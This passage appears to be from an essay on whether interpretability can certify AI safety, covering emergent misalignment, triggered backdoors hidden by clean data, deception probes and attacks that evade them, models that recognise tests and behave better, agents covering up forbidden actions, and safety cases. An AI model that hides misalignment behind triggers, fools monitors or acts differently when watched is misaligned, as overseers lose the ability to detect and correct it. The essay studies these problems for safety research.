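The best-known case of unexpected generalisation is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model a set of open questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

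In a control experiment, the insecure code stayed the same, but the user requested it for use in a computer security class. The model trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned. The code's effect on the model therefore depended on the request that came with it, and someone who reviewed only the code would have found no difference between the two datasets.

In emergent misalignment, the insecure code was bad from the start and training on it alone produced the harm, so this isn't a failure of composition. The surprise was how far the effects spread, which later work has partly explained from the model's internal parts. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls the misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a "misalignment direction"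 from the activations of one fine-tuned model, and removing it also suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in the model's original training.

Models have already learned from ordinary text what malicious characters are like. Together, these findings suggest that training on insecure code can draw on that knowledge without teaching a model a whole new character. Adjusting something the model already has may be the smallest change that fits the new examples. This makes sense in hindsight, but nobody could have predicted it from the insecure code alone, because it depends on what the model had learned before.

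Mixing in clean data and using a trigger can also hide this kind of misalignment. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19–25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then trained it on 6,000 such examples marked with a meaningless tag, plus 30,000 ordinary instructions without the tag. The rate was 39–44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. The original model's rate was 4.8%, so the altered model would have looked slightly better on tests that didn't include the tag.

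### Models and agents in combination

Whole models can also be the parts of a larger system. Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that even when each model seems safe, people can combine models to do harm that none of them would enable alone.

Groups of agents can also develop tendencies that no member shows alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, put language-model agents in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a short list, and both scored points if the names matched. The groups settled on shared names, although no agent could see the whole group's choices. Groups could also strongly favour one name over another even when agents tested individually had no preference between them.

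A small asymmetry in how agents react to each other is enough to bias a group. Suppose agents start by choosing A or B with equal probability, so testing an agent on its first choice would show no bias. After a mismatch, an agent that chose A switches with probability 0.5, and one that chose B switches with probability 0.4. Each mismatch then adds 0.1 to the expected number of agents choosing B, and over hundreds of rounds the group will usually end up with B.

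The choice of a name is harmless, but a group of agents could drift towards a worse convention in the same way. Someone could predict the group's bias from its members, but only by testing how single agents respond to every history of interaction they might meet, as well as to a fresh prompt. The individual tests failed because they left out the interactions, so this result gives no reason to think that group behaviour can't be analysed.

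### Warnings from inside the network

Most of these explanations came after the behaviour. Almost a year passed between the discovery of subliminal learning and the steering-vector account of it. A late explanation can still help developers fix a problem, but to certify a system they need to know about the problem in advance. A few experiments suggest that examining components could give early warning.

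One example comes from the German backdoor. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved a student model's activations in the direction associated with answering in German. For comparison, telling the original model to answer in German moves its activations 736 units in that direction.

| Student's training data | Shift towards German for Michael | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
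| 100,000 poisoned lists | 100 | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 600 | 74% |

The student trained only on poisoned lists never answered in German, but its activations had begun to shift. They also moved by 51 units for other names, which fits the idea that the student had tied the trait mostly to the task. Someone who measured these shifts could have learned that the lists were contaminated before clean data made the problem visible.

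However, the researchers knew to look for German. A network's activations can move in a huge number of directions, and someone would learn little from a small shift in a direction they had no reason to suspect. The weights were even less helpful, because in students with five backdoors for five languages, Clarke and colleagues found that training had changed the weights they examined mainly in directions no closer to the language directions than random ones.

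Other methods try to find a trait without being told what it is. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda present GradDiff, which identified the trait hidden in a poisoned dataset. They developed it on a testbed with both poisoned and clean datasets, a comparison that developers rarely have for real data. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 also helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents could succeed without seeing its training data. The Claude audit found that the model had unspoken suspicions of being tested. This is the most realistic example of an early warning because it came before release, but it covers only the prompts that the auditors happened to examine.

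Predicting a trait from the smallest parts of the data has also worked, at least for a trivial trait. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists of truly random numbers and no teacher. They trained a model on all the lists, then calculated how much each number would push it towards naming, say, the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy, skipping some of the numbers that pushed the other way, and its stated preference shifted as intended.

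Long and Paulo aren't sure why this works. They could calculate a number's effect only for a model they had already trained. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed. A developer therefore couldn't use a single list of risky numbers to screen the data for every later model.

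## The complex-systems objection and the study of the whole model

Critics of mechanistic interpretability think that a part's effects vary so much from one network to another, as those of Long and Paulo's random numbers do, that researchers should start from the whole. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued for this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). He was writing about understanding models, but his argument also matters for certifying them, because a certificate that relies on explaining the parts is impossible if nobody can explain them.

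### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A modern AI model is a complex system, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through many weak, nonlinear connections. Such a system has properties that its components lack.
2. A model's weights fill terabytes, but people can work only with an explanation of about a paragraph.
3. An explanation that short leaves out the edge cases, which is often where a system becomes dangerous.
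4. More than a decade of interpretability research has produced almost nothing of lasting use.

Hendrycks concludes that researchers should study models from the top down, and that people planning for safety should assume mechanistic interpretability will not work out. He compares AI with the weather and minds. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the one beside it.

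The parking example is weaker than the others because a driver can't inspect their own neurons, whereas researchers can read and change every number in a network.

### When taking a system apart goes wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has listed the conditions under which engineers can study a system's parts separately and then combine the results. Neural networks fail to meet most of these conditions.

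| Leveson's condition | Neurons in one forward pass | An agent in use |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the parts doesn't distort the system's properties | Fails for most behaviour | Fails |
| Each part operates independently | Fails | Fails |
| A part acts the same alone as in the whole | Holds, given the same input | Often fails |
| There are no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions | No feedback, but nonlinear | Fails |
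| Engineers can examine interactions in pairs | Fails | Fails |

Nobody should therefore expect to study neurons one at a time and add up the findings, but there are other ways to reason from parts. The two-case proof covers the two-neuron network, even though the network is nonlinear and its neurons share their inputs, because the proof uses the wiring as well as the neurons. Assume-guarantee proofs can even allow feedback, as long as each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier.

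Leveson also argues that safety is a property of a complete system in its setting. For example, examining one valve cannot show whether a chemical plant is safe. She also cites the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs most likely produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing and shut off the engines, even though both the legs and the software worked as designed.

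A language model that can find security holes can help a company test its own software, or help a thief break in, so a study of the weights alone could not determine whether the model is safe. The study could still establish a fact about the model that engineers could use in a wider argument about the system.

### Parts and their organisation

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) defend mechanistic research by pointing to biology. A biologist explains how a heart pumps by describing its parts, how they are arranged and what they do together. Kästner and Crook want the same kind of explanation for networks.

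Chris Olah and colleagues studied a circuit of about 50,000 weights in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They traced how neurons that detect simple stripes feed neurons that detect lines, which feed neurons that detect curves. To test whether the curve neurons were instead recognising particular curved objects, they showed the network artificial curves, and the neurons responded whatever the curves' colour or filling. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did.

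Hendrycks says that isolated components reveal far less than the organisation between them, and that models often behave much the same after someone removes an entire layer. Both points are reasonable, but the curve study was about organisation. Like self-repair, redundant layers make experiments harder to interpret, but researchers can still study how the components are organised.

The parts matter in the comparison with weather too, because forecasting models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Meteorologists have found parts of a useful size. Whether a language model has such parts is an empirical question, and Kästner and Crook think the answer will be a matter of degree. AI models are complex systems, but that rules out only the crudest ways of analysing them.

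### Terabytes and paragraphs

Hendrycks argues that if a paragraph could capture everything a terabyte-sized model does, the model could have been far smaller. A paragraph of text is roughly a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. The argument is convincing for a *complete* explanation, one from which someone could predict all the model's answers. If a model can name the capital of every country, both the model and its complete explanation have to contain the capitals.

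Defenders of interpretability accept part of this objection. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat a good explanation as a kind of compression. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. Hendrycks also calls this an assumption. Kästner and Crook find it reasonable because biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for unfamiliar systems, but that record doesn't guarantee success with language models.

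A certificate can avoid the conjecture because a machine can check a long explanation. Nobody has read all 180 million lines of the proofs that Claude wrote for open-source libraries. If a thousand people divided an explanation among themselves, there might be no one who understood the whole, but a proof checker can check all of it. People still have to understand the specification, which may be only a sentence long.

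A safety claim may also require explaining only part of the model. Whether an agent ever runs a certain command probably has little to do with the capital cities it has memorised. But proving that they make no difference is hard, because every layer passes on thousands of numbers that any later layer can use. A model's size is a serious obstacle to proofs for this reason, not because human short-term memory is limited.

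### Edge cases

Hendrycks argues that a model needs much of its complexity for cases that no simple rule handles correctly, so simplifying the model discards those cases. He gives two examples of explanations that stopped working on new inputs. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but on another dataset the same neuron responded most to different kinds of sentences. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

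These are good reasons to distrust an explanation that researchers have checked only on samples, but they don't apply in the same way to one with a proven limit on its error. When Gross and colleagues proved bounds for their tiny transformers, they assumed that whatever they couldn't explain reduced accuracy as much as possible. Their proof therefore covered the edge cases, though including them lowered the accuracy they could prove. Because the assumption is so cautious, the same approach would give useless bounds for a large model.

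Studying the whole model doesn't solve the problem of edge cases. An "honesty score" reduces thousands of activations to one number, a more drastic simplification than most circuit diagrams. A test suite omits every edge case its designers didn't think of. The problem therefore counts against Hendrycks's remedy at least as much as against mechanistic research.

### A decade of results

Hendrycks describes the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Besides the BERT and Chinchilla studies, his examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to most affect a classifier's output. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. He also cites sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

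Saliency maps are a poor example because they describe the input and aren't meant to identify a network's working parts. Kästner and Crook distinguish such tools from mechanistic research for this reason. They also describe a case where looking inside a model helped. CLIP, which matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a weakness that ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed. Researchers explained it by finding neurons that responded to both a thing and its written name, which let them predict how CLIP would handle other labels.

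The results have also improved since Hendrycks wrote. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken suspicions of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The field's usefulness is no longer "roughly nonexistent", though its guarantees about language models still are. Nobody has certified an important behaviour of a language model by explaining its parts, and researchers still can't calculate the accuracy of a network with 432 weights as well as they can measure it by sampling.

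### Reading and steering representations

Hendrycks's preferred alternative is representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers often start with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose a layer had only two neurons. Over many prompts that tell the model to be honest, their activations average (2, 5). Over matching prompts that tell it to lie, they average (4, 1). Subtracting the honest average from the lying one gives (2, −4), a candidate direction for lying. Researchers can then score any new reply:

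score = 2 × (first activation) − 4 × (second activation)

The honest average scores −16 and the lying average scores 4, so researchers might flag any reply that scores above the midpoint, −6. To steer the model towards honesty, they subtract a multiple of (2, −4) from its activations while it runs. A probe uses a similar formula, but training sets its numbers to best separate labelled examples.

Hendrycks reports that he and his colleagues have used representation engineering to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. He presents it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but Kästner and Crook count it as a form of mechanistic interpretability, since a component can be a pattern spread over many neurons. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which components to study, and less about whether to look inside the model.

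Probes can work well on the kinds of examples researchers test. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set a probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies from Llama 3.3 70B. At that setting, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. They still judged this performance too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

An attacker can make a probe far less reliable. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues optimised attacks to get harmful answers while keeping the activations looking harmless. Some probes went from catching 100% of harmful replies to catching none, and the attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. But disguising the activations made the model perform worse on a harder task, writing database code.

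A probe may also have learned the wrong thing. If every prompt about lying contained the word "pretend", the direction (2, −4) might represent pretending. Google DeepMind's Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by detecting only explicit plans to lie, then miss real strategic deception. They had expected probes that used a few sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this mostly turned out to be false.

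Tools that read a model's internal concepts directly are improving, but they still make errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe changes to the Jacobian lens, which turns middle-layer activations into words by averaging estimates from many positions in a text. Some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the average. The new version groups similar activations, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one.

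None of these tools provides a certificate. For that, researchers would have to prove that the score exceeds −6 *whenever* the model is lying, which would require a precise definition of lying and a bound that covers every input. But probes have a practical advantage as monitors because they use activations that the model computes anyway. A developer can therefore check every reply with little extra computation and send the suspicious ones for a closer look.

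### What clean tests can establish

Developers can also test the whole model without examining its internals. They then don't have to choose the right parts to study, but the tests provide weak evidence about rare failures.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of uses, and a developer runs n independent tests drawn from the same kind of use. The chance that every test is clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

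If a system's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If p were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
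| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. Aircraft engineers have the same problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures of a system to occur less than about once per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. So engineers combine tests with knowledge of how the parts fail and how the backups work. Aviation therefore doesn't support the idea that testing the whole can replace studying the parts.

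Tests also have to be independent. A developer might write 1,000 scenarios and have an AI model reword each one 1,000 times. If failures depend on the scenario and not on the wording, these million tests count as only 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures in a billion uses.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs the agent receives in use resemble those in the tests. It does not hold for attackers, who search for inputs that make the agent fail instead of drawing them at random. It can also be wrong if users change their habits or the agent gets a new tool.

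### Models that suspect a test

A model can behave better in tests than in use if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to build a steering vector for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

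A run of 300 tests without a failure would have put the rate below 1%, but that bound would have held only for situations the model recognised as tests. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and changing a model's activations can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such effects is a core difficulty of the method.

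A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also leave a developer with few usable tests. Suppose a model suspects an evaluation in 950 of 1,000 tests, and the developer relies only on the other 50. Even if those 50 showed no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it would otherwise have acted differently. If it were equally suspicious in real use, the tests might still be representative. To find out, developers need to compare how often it suspects a test in each setting, and check whether its behaviour changes when the suspicion does. The model's written reasoning can't fully answer this, since Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes had suspicions that it didn't express. For this purpose, testing the whole model also requires examining its internals.

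### How the laboratories changed course

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar reason for looking inside models. He wrote that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He was willing to bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

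Amodei could point to rapid progress at the time. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Even so, a scan that usually finds problems can still miss some, so it cannot guarantee that a model has none. Hendrycks adds that a real MRI scanner detects blood flow in regions of the brain without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so he thinks the MRI comparison supports top-down methods.

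Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks, starting with the simplest method that might work. Nanda and colleagues said they were disappointed by progress on the more ambitious goal. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair made experiments hard to interpret. The behaviour they needed to explain had also become much more complicated with agents that take many steps and use tools.

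The team led by Neel Nanda described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and said partial understanding was already useful, but didn't claim that full reverse-engineering was impossible. Nanda has been blunter in interviews. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him on guarantees: "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough".

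Some researchers think this gives up too much. One reply to Nanda and colleagues' post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. This disagreement matters for certification because tools that help with next year's audit may contribute little to a proof covering every input.

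Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks completely, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Examining a model's activations becomes more important when developers can learn less from what it writes.

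AI agents had also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to know what a model was "thinking" in such cases and what led to its decisions. These reasons are about urgency and don't show that complete understanding is impossible. The team also continues to study how models think at several levels of detail.

At least one company is still interested in studying a model's components. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability is far better than he had feared.

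### Safety cases

In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, engineers combine evidence about a system's parts and the whole system in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Unlike a certificate, a safety case usually makes a claim about risk, though it can include certificates as evidence.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to handle its billing, and the worst outcome would be the permanent loss of patient records. A simple safety case might combine three claims.

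| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to delete records | 1 million clean tests of the complete agent | At most 3 attempts in 1 million tasks |
| A probe stops almost every attempt | 300 staged attempts, all stopped | At most 1% get through |
| The agent can't delete the backups | A proof about the storage software | Every command the agent can send |

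The first two limits multiply to 3 deletions in 100 million tasks, or 30 in a billion instead of 3,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold. After a deletion, staff can restore whatever the backups contain. The hospital can make this argument without explaining the whole model, and the proof about the backups doesn't depend on the model's weights.

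The multiplication assumes that the probe catches real attempts as often as staged ones. Suppose the agent tries to delete records only in conversations in Welsh, and the probe never works in Welsh. The probe then stops nothing, so the limit is still 3 in a million. The tests and the probe each looked reassuring but failed in the same situation. A reviewer would have to look for such shared causes of failure, and studying the model's components could help find them.

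The claim also applies only to this version of the agent, using these tools for this kind of work. If the hospital installs a new model, it needs to redo the tests and the probe, though the proof about the backups still holds. If the agent attempts a deletion far more often than the tests predicted, the hospital should stop relying on the case until it knows why.

Leveson warns that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Many of the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for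 30 years.
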